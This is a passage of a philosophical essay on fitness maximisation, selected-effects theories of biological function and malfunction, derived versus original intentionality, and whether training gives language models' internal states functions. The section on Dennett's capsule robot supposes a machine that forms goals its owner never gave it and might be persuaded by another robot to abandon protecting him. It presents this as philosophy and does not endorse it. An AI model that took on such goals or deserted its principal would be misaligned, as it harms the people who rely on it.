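Two further ideas connect the equation to the program. There is "scope for selection" if some inheritable quantity, real or merely possible, would change in frequency, which happens whenever individuals differ in fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available option would spread if any individual adopted it. Suppose five eggs is the best number. If every bird lays five, there is neither scope nor potential. If every bird lays three, there is no scope, because they all do equally badly, but there is potential, because a bird that laid five would do better. If some lay three and others five, there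 is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with relative fitness. Grafen proves all of this in general terms. He also proves the converse of the case where every bird lays five, which is that if there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is behaving optimally.

These four links show why it can be useful to reason about an animal as though it were choosing, without supposing that it wants offspring. They also rest on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair (a parent's two copies of a gene are equally likely to reach the offspring), that all individuals face the same problem, and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which credits an individual with its effects on relatives' reproduction in proportion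 to how closely they are related. Selection that depends on how common each type is, as in the prisoner's dilemma, has proved harder to include. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that such selection maximises anything closely related to fitness.

Birch's more basic objection is that the links describe populations with no scope and no potential for selection, but those aren't always the populations in which gene frequencies stop changing. One copy of the gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia protects people against malaria, and two copies cause the anaemia. Where malaria is common, both versions of the gene persist at stable frequencies. There is still scope for selection, because people with one copy are fitter than those who inherit the anaemia or no protection.

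A population can also start at the optimum and leave it within a generation. When everyone carries one copy of each version and so has the best available traits, there is no scope and no potential for selection. But if they mate at random, only half of their children will be like them. A quarter will have two copies of one version, and a quarter two copies of the other. The links therefore don't establish that evolution takes organisms to an optimum or keeps them there. They don't establish that it moves organisms toward one either, because they hold just as well when types replace one another in a circle, as the bacteria did.

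Grafen himself has pointed out cases like these, but he still sees "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this claims too much. Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Grafen also insists that biologists' idea of fitness maximisation is not the mathematician's idea of a quantity that a system always increases. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte are broadly sympathetic to Grafen's project. One can share that sympathy without thinking that evolution has anything like a loss function.

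### When selection does maximise something

Selection sometimes maximises a fixed function. This happens when organisms copy themselves exactly, each variant's fitness stays constant, and the population is large enough that chance matters little. The fittest variant present then takes over, and mean fitness rises to that variant's fitness.

The conditions are stricter for sexual species. Birch describes models in which fitness depends on a single place in the genome, mating is random, variants differ only in survival, and no variant's fitness depends on how common it is. In these models mean fitness reliably rises and the stable resting points are maxima, though a population may stop at a low peak nearby and never reach a higher one. If any of these assumptions fails, the result no longer follows. The geneticist Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that when fitness depends on just two places in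 the genome, mean fitness can fall and evolution can stop far from any peak.

Mutation may help over longer periods. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops. A mutation that protected against malaria without the risk of anaemia, for instance, might let the population move on. At the last stop, every organism does the best it can given what the others do. Birch notes that the population gets there only if its environment stays much the same for long enough and its genes can change in the necessary ways. Even then, each organism may be maximising something that depends on the rest of the population, as the defectors do.

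Birch suggests using these conditions to learn about the past. Some traits come close to maximising fitness among the feasible alternatives. If selection produces such traits only under special conditions, finding one is evidence that similar conditions held while it evolved, and biologists can test this. The approach treats maximisation as a hypothesis about one trait in one species, which seems safer than assuming that evolution always maximises fitness.

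### Whether fitness is a target

Sotala denies that fitness is selection's criterion, a separate question from whether selection generally maximises fitness. He is replying to an argument about AI whose premise is that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, and he regards that premise as loose shorthand. In his view, selection targets the trait itself, and fitness measures how strongly selection acts on it.

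His main example is a breeder who likes pale moths. The light version of a gene has a 60% share and the dark version has 40%. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If each breeding moth passes on a hundred copies of the gene, the light version leaves 45 copies for every one it had and the dark version leaves 32.5. The mean is 40, so the light version's share becomes 0.6 × 45 / 40, or 67.5%. The number 45 measures how much the breeder favoured lightness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for high fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the choosing instead.

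Pale peppered moths were common in the wild in England until soot blackened the trees and made dark moths harder for birds to see. When the air got cleaner, pale moths became common again. Sotala sees this as selection for light colouring, then for dark, then for light again, and thinks the word "fitness" makes three different processes sound like one. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) partly supports this view. It examines four definitions of fitness, concludes that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection, and argues that the basic theory of evolution can do without the term.

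One of several objections from Sotala's readers compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo. The program is rewarded for winning throughout training, even though a tactic that beats weak opponents may stop working once they learn to counter it. In the same way, a moth's colour might be a tactic, and leaving offspring might be the equivalent of winning. Sotala replied that the bacteria are more like a program that was rewarded for winning at first and for losing later. But Sotala's comparison is based only on the traits. Making the toxin and not making it are opposite traits, but each spread because the bacteria that had it left more descendants at the time.

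One criterion does seem to apply throughout, then, but it's a thin one, because leaving more copies than one's rivals is very nearly what it means for selection to keep a variant. The rules of Go, by contrast, define winning without mentioning which programs training will keep. Being fitter still isn't quite the same as leaving more copies, because fitness is an expected number of offspring. Lightning can kill the better camouflaged of two moths, and the other may then leave more offspring without having been fitter. Another reader asked how Sotala's own description could ever be wrong, since the traits that evolution selected will always turn out to have been fitter. That worry applies to anyone who identifies the criterion only by looking at what survived.

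A more specific criterion can be wrong. Suppose an engineer keeps the fastest robots, and all of them happen to be blue. Philosophers would say that there was selection *of* blue robots but selection *for* speed. Painting a slow robot blue wouldn't save it, so it was speed that made the difference. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini have challenged the use of this distinction in evolutionary theory, and Sober has replied to them. In the robots' case, at least, the test doesn't depend on what the engineer had in mind. One could test the moths similarly by putting dark and pale ones on clean and sooty bark and counting how many of each the birds take. The answer is a fact about causes, so there can be a selection criterion that nobody chose.

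Other readers granted that "evolution optimised for fitness" is sloppy but thought the wording mattered little. They were more interested in whether drives that evolved in one environment lead to quite different behaviour in another, with contraception as the usual example. Another commenter on the post discussed why organisms don't aim at fitness themselves. A dragonfly would need a much bigger brain to understand fitness, and the space and energy for that brain would interfere with living as a dragonfly, so it leaves more offspring without one. Selection for fitness can therefore work against organisms that represent fitness.

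People who call fitness evolution's objective also have to decide which measure of fitness they mean. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* points out that theorists have measured it differently from the beginning. Some count surviving offspring, while others compare that number with rivals' numbers, and they measure over different lengths of time. In machine learning, the code specifies which quantity training lowered. A population of moths has no such code, and theorists choose the measure that suits the problem.

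In a related argument, Toffoli says that selection did not require the cheetah to be fast. It required only an advantage over rivals, which stealth or a different metabolism might also have provided. He is willing to call long-term inclusive fitness the "genuine objective function", but he holds that people can say the design was for speed only afterwards. A racehorse breeder can make speed the goal before the first foal is born, and be disappointed if the foal is slow. Nobody set that goal for the cheetah, so no one's plan fails when a cub is born with a twisted leg, though most people would say that something is wrong with the leg.

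## Can something be faulty if nobody intended it to do anything?

Someone who says that something is wrong with the cheetah cub's leg means that a cheetah's leg is for running and this leg doesn't work for that, not just that the leg is unusual or that they feel sorry for the cub. Many philosophers of biology think such a claim can be literally true even though nobody intended the leg for anything. Their best-established explanation is the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept it. If they are right, a thing can be faulty even if nobody set the standard it fails to meet.

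### A trait's history and its present condition

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than those whose hearts pumped badly, which is partly why animals have hearts today. The noise made no such difference. Pumping is therefore the heart's function and thumping is a side effect, even though a healthy heart does both. Neander (1991) argued in *Functions as Selected Effects* that biology needs a notion of function that allows for failure, and that this notion has to be historical.

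The philosopher Garson, who has done much to develop the theory, uses the example of zebra stripes. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, and biologists say that zebras have stripes in order to keep biting flies away. This seems backwards, because stripes have to exist before they can deter a fly. Garson answers that zebras have stripes today partly because stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, which left more offspring than their stripeless rivals and passed the stripes on.

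A trait's function therefore depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock, which is igneous because of how it formed, whatever has happened to it since. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping because pumping caused earlier hearts to spread, and it is malfunctioning because it can't pump now.

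Something can be rare, or rarely succeed, without being faulty in this sense. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and Garson says their odd features have functions too. A failure also isn't always a malfunction. If a zebra moves to a place without biting flies, its stripes no longer deter any, but nothing is wrong with them.

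In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) defines function by history. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and it exists partly because they did it. If drifting molecules happened to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would beat just as yours does, but it would have no function, because it wouldn't be a copy of anything. Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it and compares them to people who take fool's gold for gold.

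A related objection is that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so "function" can't mean "effect for which selection kept it". Millikan replies that she isn't trying to describe what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is like the statement that water is H₂O, which describes what water is, even though people talked about water for thousands of years without knowing its composition. This answers both objections, but it also means that people who say something is wrong with the cub's leg may mean something that selection doesn't provide.

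### Functions without copying

Brains acquire much of what they do within a lifetime, and neurons don't have offspring. Garson therefore extends the theory to things that persist without being copies of anything. A neuron that outlasts its neighbours because of something it does gains a function, and a habit gains one in the same way. If a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and the piercing cry becomes its usual cry for that reason, then the cry's function is to bring the father. Garson argues that a function of this kind explains why the thing is there, and that the thing can fail to perform it, just as with inherited traits, so requiring copying would be arbitrary.

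But hard rocks also persist. On a beach, soft rocks wear away sooner, so the rocks that eventually remain are there because they are hard. Yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting the waves, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. If the extended theory implies that rocks have functions, it probably doesn't capture what biologists mean by "function".

Garson first answered that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Neander then gave the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the surf. Garson added that each member of a population must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. His critics replied with the examples of rocks that crash together as they roll down a mountain and rocks left for a long time in a tumbler.

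His latest version, adapted from a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Schulte, requires the members of a population to use some common resource, so that one member's use helps or hinders the others. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, because whichever eats it deprives the other. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but don't use up anything other rocks need.

This version works for the rocks, but it is less clear how it applies to habits. Two ways of crying don't obviously draw on a common resource, unless the occasions when the baby cries count as a resource. The condition may also exclude too much. Garson discusses two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. The biologist Richard Lewontin counts this as natural selection, but the strains don't form a population in Garson's sense, so whatever makes one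 strain multiply faster would have no function there.

Requiring copying again wouldn't remove the difficulty. Garson points out that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and that a machine could accidentally duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Neither crystals nor ball bearings seem to gain functions this way. It's hard to say whether his new condition excludes them, since crystals growing in the same water might well compete for the same minerals. Both the original theory and the extended one still need a good account of which kinds of selection create functions.

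The extension also allows one trait to have conflicting functions. In Garson's example, evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things like food and sex. If someone becomes addicted to cocaine, learning might give the same system the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of food and sex. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objects that a theory shouldn't produce contradictory norms. Garson welcomes the result and compares it to a theory of belief that allows people to hold conflicting beliefs. He may be right about how functions arise, but if he is, we can't conclude that nothing is wrong with a reward system just because it does what some process selected it to do.

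### Whether a heart that can't pump has a function

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies, who wants to remove all norms from nature, argues that the selected-effects theory can't account for malfunction even on its own terms. Sullivan-Bissett (2017) sets out his argument and answers it in *Malfunction Defended*.

Davies argues that the norm of pumping doesn't apply to a heart that can't pump. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, and a heart that can't pump lacks the property that defines that type, although it still belongs to the broader type "hearts". Davies compares this to moths. When soot blackened the trees, selection favoured dark wings, but the norm for dark wings doesn't make pale wings defective. Applying the norm to everything in the broader type would be no better, because pale wings would then have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark.

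Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument doesn't apply to hearts that fail later in life. A heart that pumped for sixty years before disease stopped it had the property that selection favoured. Davies assumes without argument that a heart must keep this property to remain in the type, and the theory's defenders have no reason to accept that assumption.

Some hearts are defective from birth, though, and she thinks a good theory should cover those as well. She proposes that a part of the body has the function of pumping if it meets two conditions. Its structure must fall within a certain range, which allows for limited departures from the way working hearts develop. It must also descend from at least one heart in that range that could pump and that selection kept because it pumped. A part can meet both conditions without being able to pump properly.

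She illustrates this with Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one in 100,000 people. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, disrupt the development of the arms and the heart, often leaving a defect in the wall between the heart's left and right sides. A heart with this defect works less well, but it is still recognisably a heart, so it counts as malfunctioning. A shapeless lump of tissue where the heart should be would fall outside the range and have no function.

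It is rather vague how far a structure can differ from a working heart and still be a heart. Sullivan-Bissett speaks of a "reasonable attempt" to produce a heart, and admits that this is a metaphor, since selection attempts nothing. She thinks the facts about which structures selection favoured will settle the limit in each case. That may be optimistic, but there can be clear cases on either side of a vague boundary.

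Davies might respond that selection works against the mutation just as it worked against pale wings, so the two should have the same status. The answer has to be that their histories differ. Selection had kept pale wings because they hid moths on clean bark, so they are good at a different job. The mutated heart departs from hearts that worked and, as far as anyone knows, has no other job. Maarten Franssen has a simpler reply, which Sullivan-Bissett reports in a note. Selection can favour a type because its members do well on average, even if some of them never worked. If so, the type that spread included defective hearts all along.

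### Properties that always occur together

The distinction between the heart's function and its side effects depends on selection having favoured pumping blood and not making a thumping sound. But the ancestors whose hearts pumped also had hearts that thumped. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) argue that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If a breeder who wants woollier sheep also gets floppier ears, we can ask which trait the breeder was selecting for, but natural selection has no breeder to ask.

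Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument. Saying that there was selection for the heart's pumping and not for its thumping implies that pumping would have spread without the noise, but the noise wouldn't have spread without the pumping. According to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, such a claim can be true only if a mind does the selecting or if there are laws about which traits selection favours. Selection has no mind, and they think there are no such laws, because whether a trait such as large size helps or harms an animal depends so heavily on circumstances.

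Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, had already answered an earlier version of the argument by Fodor alone. Sober says that selection is for whatever trait causes survival and reproduction, just as the engineer kept robots because they were fast, not because they were blue. In his own example, a toy rather than an engineer does the selecting. It sorts marbles through round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red, so only red marbles get through. The toy still selects for roundness, not redness, although it has no mind, and Fodor agreed.

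Sober suggests asking how animals would fare if their hearts thumped without pumping blood, or pumped it silently. When two genes always occur together, researchers can disable each in turn and see which one affects survival. He also argues that there are general laws of selection. If a population has more males than females, mating is random, and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, selection will favor producing daughters. This holds for any species that meets these conditions, so dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out general laws.

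*Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, illustrates the puzzle with a frog that snaps at passing flies. The frog might have adapted to catch flies, or to catch small dark moving things. If every small dark thing that flew past its ancestors was a fly, both descriptions fit what happened. On Sober's approach, the question is what would have helped those ancestors. Pale flies would have helped if the frogs could catch them, but dark pellets without nourishment would not. Darkness therefore mattered only as a cue, and being a fly mattered only because flies are food, so the snapping is for getting food. A frog that snaps at a pellet fails to get any, although nothing in its eyes or tongue is malfunctioning.

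In replies to their critics for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini insist that there is a fact about which traits cause fitness and that scientists can often discover it. They deny only that a general theory of selection can explain the difference between those traits and others. This concession seems to be enough for the selected-effects theory. On that theory, what hearts are for depends on what made earlier hearts spread, whether that follows from a general law or from the particular history of hearts.

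### Whether a function needs a designer

Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, accepts that hearts and kidneys have functions, but argues that this makes sense only if something designed them. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he says that anything that can work properly has a design plan, which specifies how it should respond in various circumstances and for what purpose. For example, a car's thermostat should open when the engine reaches a certain temperature, and a body should sweat when it overheats. He allows at first that undirected evolution might "perhaps" have supplied our design plans, but says that the central cases involve conscious designers. According to a summary by the Gifford Archives, he later rejects several attempts to explain functions without a designer, including Millikan's.

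Wunder (2008), in *Anti-naturalism and proper function*, replies to Plantinga that we can base talk of an organ's proper function on health, a concept that applies most naturally to living things and only awkwardly to radios. He also argues that Plantinga demands too strict an analysis, quoting Richard Swinburne's point that nobody can state exactly what makes something a game, yet people use the word well because they learned it from standard examples. exapologist (2010), in *Wunder's Critique of Plantinga's Argument*, summarises the further point that hearts and eyes are at least as clear examples of things that work properly as any machine, so it isn't obvious that designed things should be the model for the rest.

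The appeal to health has a weakness, because many theorists explain disease as a kind of dysfunction. If health just means that the body's parts are working properly, it can't also explain what working properly is. The selected-effects theory avoids this circularity by appealing to a trait's history of births and deaths, which we can describe without mentioning health or function. Plantinga's opponents therefore have a stronger case if they use both ordinary examples and selection. The examples show that we can recognise a bad heart without knowing about a designer, and selection explains what the examples have in common.

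His discussion of machines shows a difference between them and organs. He imagines making a refrigerator that is supposed to stay at 33°F but, because of his own incompetence, stays between 70°F and 85°F. It works exactly as he designed it to, but the design is bad for its purpose. An organ can also work as it did in successful ancestors and still seem badly made, as some people think the human knee is. The selected-effects theory does not count such a knee as malfunctioning. Anyone who calls it a bad design is comparing it with a knee an engineer might have built, or thinking of the pain it causes.

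### Functions without a history

Robert Cummins, another philosopher, defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, without mentioning purposes or history. The heart's function is to pump, for example, because that is its contribution to the body's capacity to distribute nutrients. An accidental double's heart would have this function from its first beat. The approach resembles an engineer's explanation of an unfamiliar machine, and it doesn't require knowing how the part evolved.

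But Cummins's approach makes functions very easy to find. Millikan notes that clouds arguably have the function of making rain, since they contribute this to the water cycle, although they have no purpose. Davies prefers Cummins's approach but tries to limit it. Brandon (2001), reviewing Davies's *Norms of Nature*, explains that Davies allows functions only where parts contribute to the capacity of a system at a higher level. Davies regards the water cycle as a mere cycle, so on his account clouds have no function. Even so, Brandon says, Davies has to accept more functions than most people would.

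The bigger problem for our question is malfunction. On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can do the thing in question. Millikan replies that a defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it can't open one. Likewise, a diseased heart is still for pumping blood. Cummins's account is useful for explaining what a system's parts do, but it provides no standard for judging a part faulty when it can't do what it is for.

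Organisational accounts try to find a norm in the way living things maintain themselves. A heart pumps blood around the body, and the blood keeps the heart muscle alive, so pumping helps to maintain the system the heart depends on. On this view, a heart ought to pump because the body needs pumping to survive. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) describes a related family of views on which a part's function is an effect that it keeps producing despite disturbances, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. All of these approaches can give functions to the accidental double.

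Accounts that base function on self-maintenance have their own difficult cases. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but Garson lists candle flames among the things to which biologists don't assign functions. Defenders can exclude the flame by requiring a more complex organisation, with parts that depend on one another. Reproduction is harder to accommodate, since a salmon's reproductive organs help produce young salmon but do nothing to keep the parent alive. The standard for working properly also depends on which account is used. A drive that shortened an animal's life but greatly increased its number of offspring could be doing what selection kept it for while working against the animal's self-maintenance.

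Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, would keep selected functions but put function before selection. On the selected-effects theory, the first heart that pumped had no function, because no earlier heart had spread by pumping. Rama suggests that a trait already has a function when it helps an organism regulate its dealings with its environment, and that selection favours the trait because of that function. He presents this as a sketch. It would give the first heart a function, but he would need to explain what, before any selection has taken place, makes a trait's contribution a function rather than a lucky effect.

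### What selection can't supply

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait can be faulty even if nobody intended it to do anything. Garson thinks such faults are as real as gravity or mass and don't depend on anyone's values, whereas Daniel Dennett thinks functions depend partly on interpretation. But Garson says he uses "normative" in a "fairly deflationary way", meaning only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. This sense of the word distinguishes a malfunctioning heart from one that people merely dislike, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care whether the heart works.

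A malfunctioning trait doesn't necessarily harm anyone or need repair. Garson mentions the hypothesis that the function of male jealousy is to make men wary of raising another man's child. If that is right, a man who never feels jealous, however suspicious the circumstances, may have a malfunctioning trait. It doesn't follow that he should see a doctor, or that he or anyone else is worse off. Most people have a reason to repair a failing heart because they want to live, and that reason would be just as strong if hearts had no evolutionary history. In psychiatry, Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" account of disorder therefore requires harm as well as a failure of function.

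Some philosophers doubt that selection supplies a real standard. Bauer points out that although some lineages survive and others die out, it's unclear what standard the survivors could have met. He quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that we treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", although survival is not a goal of an animal's organs. Davies suspects that when we say a heart is "supposed to" pump, we are expressing our own expectation that it will, because most of the hearts we have examined do. Bauer defends norms in nature but thinks these doubts are reasonable.

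These arguments are convincing if "supposed to" implies that somebody ought to do something. They don't refute Garson's weaker sense, because it relies on a causal difference between the heart's pumping and its thumping that exists whatever we expect. In this weaker sense, a brain's reward system is malfunctioning if selection kept it because it steered animals towards food and an injury leaves it unable to respond to food at all.

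The same reasoning can't show that selection's own criterion was faulty. An engineer who keeps the fastest robots can ask whether speed serves the purpose she had for them. Selection has no purpose that leaving more offspring than one's rivals could serve, and this criterion wasn't itself selected over others for some useful effect. It therefore has no selected function to fail at. If a reward system made an animal frightened all its life and the animal's ancestors left more offspring as a result, the system works perfectly by selection's criterion. Calling the outcome bad requires some other standard, such as the animal's interests.

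Garson cites the biologist David Sloan Wilson's example of water striders, insects in which selection among individuals may favour male sexual aggression while selection among groups works against it. A male's aggression could then be right by one process and wrong by the other. Selection among groups can't settle the conflict, because it has its own criterion, how well groups do against other groups, and nothing in either process determines which criterion should take priority.

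## Are a machine's purposes borrowed from its designer in a way that ours are not?

A heart can malfunction even though nobody intended it to pump. Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, points out that theories of biological function cannot appeal to anyone's intentions, whereas people commonly think that an artefact has a function only because somebody intended it to. If so, a machine borrows its purposes from people, while an animal's purposes are its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this contrast because he thinks our purposes are borrowed too.

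### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's first example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the coin's size, weight and metal put the machine into a certain state, and it accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc has the same effect, and we say the machine has made a mistake.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish those minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters, so the machine works well there. But the quarter-balboa, a fake in the United States, is now the right coin, and the machine makes an error when it accepts a US quarter, even though its insides haven't changed.

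Dennett also asks whether the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa is correct. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could recognise these coins, the acceptance is already correct, even if nobody has reset the counter that recorded ten years of American quarters. If the machine arrived by accident, the acceptance is neither right nor wrong. The machine acquires its new function only when someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

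Dennett explains in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he chose such a simple device so that nobody would argue about it. His opponents agree with him that the only grounds for calling an acceptance an error are the purposes of the people who use the machine. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the example irrelevant for that reason, since artefacts have only "derived intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a map is about a city. It is derived, or borrowed, if it depends on what somebody else means or wants, and original if it doesn't.

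John Searle is the best-known defender of the view that minds have original intentionality and computers don't. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he argues that nothing in a computer's physics makes its states symbols. People interpret them as symbols, and so lend them some of the meaning that their own thoughts already have. Fred Dretske likewise held that computers manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols mean.

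Fodor tried to explain how a thought can be mistaken without mentioning designers or natural selection. Suppose you see a cow in the dark and think "horse". Cows can cause this thought only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows never did. The thought is therefore about horses, and you are mistaken about the cow. Dennett asks how Fodor knows that the thought means "horse" and not "horse or something that looks like one", which would make the thought true. He doubts that Fodor can answer without considering what the thought is for, which would bring back the designers or the selection that Fodor wanted to avoid.

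### The robot and its sleeping owner

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You could put the capsule in a fixed building, but someone might decide to build a motorway there. So you build a robot to carry it around, find energy and keep out of danger. You'll be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so yours may have to compete or ally with other robots.

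The robot's plans will lead it to form goals you never gave it. Some may take a century to achieve, and some may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you. According to Dennett, anyone who thinks the vending machine has only borrowed purposes must say the same of this robot, however well it plans and explains what it is doing.

But people are in much the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for genes. Like the sleeping owner, genes can't react quickly to events, so their survival depends on a body that can. The body's goals may then conflict with the genes' survival, as the robot's may conflict with its owner's. Dennett concludes that if the robot's purposes are borrowed from its designer, ours are borrowed from natural selection.

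It seems odd to borrow a purpose from a process that has none. Dennett agrees that natural selection represents nothing, but he sees this as an advantage of his view. If every purpose had to come from an earlier one, there would be no first purpose. Looking for a second designer to judge the crooked mechanic's aims led to the same problem. On Dennett's account, the series starts with natural selection, which produces creatures with purposes without representing any itself.

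Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that explaining where something came from doesn't show that it is borrowed. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but its colour isn't borrowed from his carefulness. People who call a computer's purposes derived are making a stronger claim, that the programmer's design is enough by itself to explain what the computer is supposed to do.

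He argues that selection can't provide this for a heart. Selection favoured your ancestors' hearts, not yours, so the explanation works only if yours is the same type of thing. If the type is defined as whatever has the function of pumping, the explanation assumes the function it was supposed to explain. Shape can't define the type either, since a fish's heart looks quite different from ours and some hearts are malformed. Defining the type by ancestry alone would put an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. Excluding the foreleg seems to require saying that selection favoured it for something else, which again relies on function.

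If this argument works, it threatens every function that rests on selection, not only those of minds, and Sullivan-Bissett combined structure and descent to try to meet such worries. The point about the shirt is harder to answer. A purpose can owe its existence to something else without continuing to depend on it. The vending machine's purpose still depends on its users, because which of its responses count as errors changes when they want a different coin. By contrast, a change in selection today would not change what you want for dinner. The robot is more like you than like the vending machine in this respect, because if its owner died in the capsule, the plans it had formed would still guide what it did.

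### Is there a fact about what selection favoured?

Dennett thinks that functions are always partly a matter of interpretation. Many animals, including fish and humans, have brain circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. One could say that the circuit detects symmetry, in which case it responds correctly to a church front, or that it detects being looked at, in which case the same response is a mistake.

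Dennett prefers the second description because it explains why the circuit is useful. But natural selection left no instructions that settle exactly what the circuit is for, and he holds that when several interpretations fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. He adds that what a designer says doesn't settle the question either, since someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce something that is useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight.

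Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with Dennett that natural selection matters, but argues that what selection favoured is a matter of history, not interpretation. We may not know that history, but, as she writes, "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". Dennett's wider doubts come from W. V. Quine's argument that we could reinterpret all of a person's beliefs and desires together and still make sense of everything the person does. Millikan replies that this argument doesn't apply to selection, because selection has no beliefs or desires to reinterpret.

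She accepts that functions can be unclear in particular cases. The peacock's tail is supposedly a compromise between selection for flying and selection for attracting a mate. It may also be vague whether a frog's tongue is for catching flies or for getting food. But such problems are local, so doubts about what the tail is for don't cast doubt on what the peacock's heart is for.

Millikan's view fits the clear cases better. A biologist may have to guess what a circuit did for ancient fish, but the guess is about something that happened, and further evidence could show that it was wrong. Dennett's view is more convincing when two descriptions fit all the evidence. The video game experiment described below shows that this can happen with machines too.

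### Purposes acquired by learning

Dretske thought that a machine could acquire purposes of its own by learning. Suppose engineers give a robot a sensor to signal that a charging point is near. At first, the signal has this function only because the engineers assigned it. If the robot then learns to move towards whatever triggers the signal, because doing so has led to a full battery, then on Dretske's view the signal has a function that doesn't depend on what the engineers wanted. He thought people could build an artefact that would acquire original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

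Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp boundary between learning and using what one has learned. While the robot is learning, whatever triggers the signal helps determine what the signal means, so nothing can trigger it by mistake. Mistakes become possible only after learning ends, but there is no clear point at which it does. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that learning doesn't explain error in the way Dretske needs. Dennett adds that a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything. If learning can give an action a purpose within a lifetime, selection should be able to do so over many generations.

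Language models are a real case to which Dretske's suggestion might apply. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that three processes can make some outcomes count as successes for a system: natural selection, contributing to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. The paper suggests that training does this for language models.

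In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training is a form of selection, and that it can give some of a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. These states are patterns of numbers that the model computes between receiving some text and producing more. Training changes the model so that useful patterns stay and others disappear. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with such states understands anything.

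Their first argument concerns training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely. A pattern that distinguishes Canberra from Sydney helps the model name Australia's capital correctly, so training tends to preserve it. If the pattern later leads the model to name Sydney, the model is wrong by a standard that comes from its training, whether or not any user notices.

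Their second and more controversial argument is that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They later found patterns in its internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's piece. When they changed a pattern to record an opponent's piece as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The patterns had helped the model predict legal moves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the patterns' function is to track the board. They admit that Othello has fixed rules and ordinary text mostly doesn't, so the argument may apply only in limited areas.

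The intervention matters because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, finding a pattern in a model that matches something in the world doesn't show that the model represents it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the right history. On their view, if a model's random starting numbers happened to be exactly those of a trained model, it would behave in the same way but its states would have no functions, just as an accidental double's heart would have none on Millikan's theory. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to error, arguing that once a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for something else is a mistake.

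### Whether training only passes on the raters' purposes

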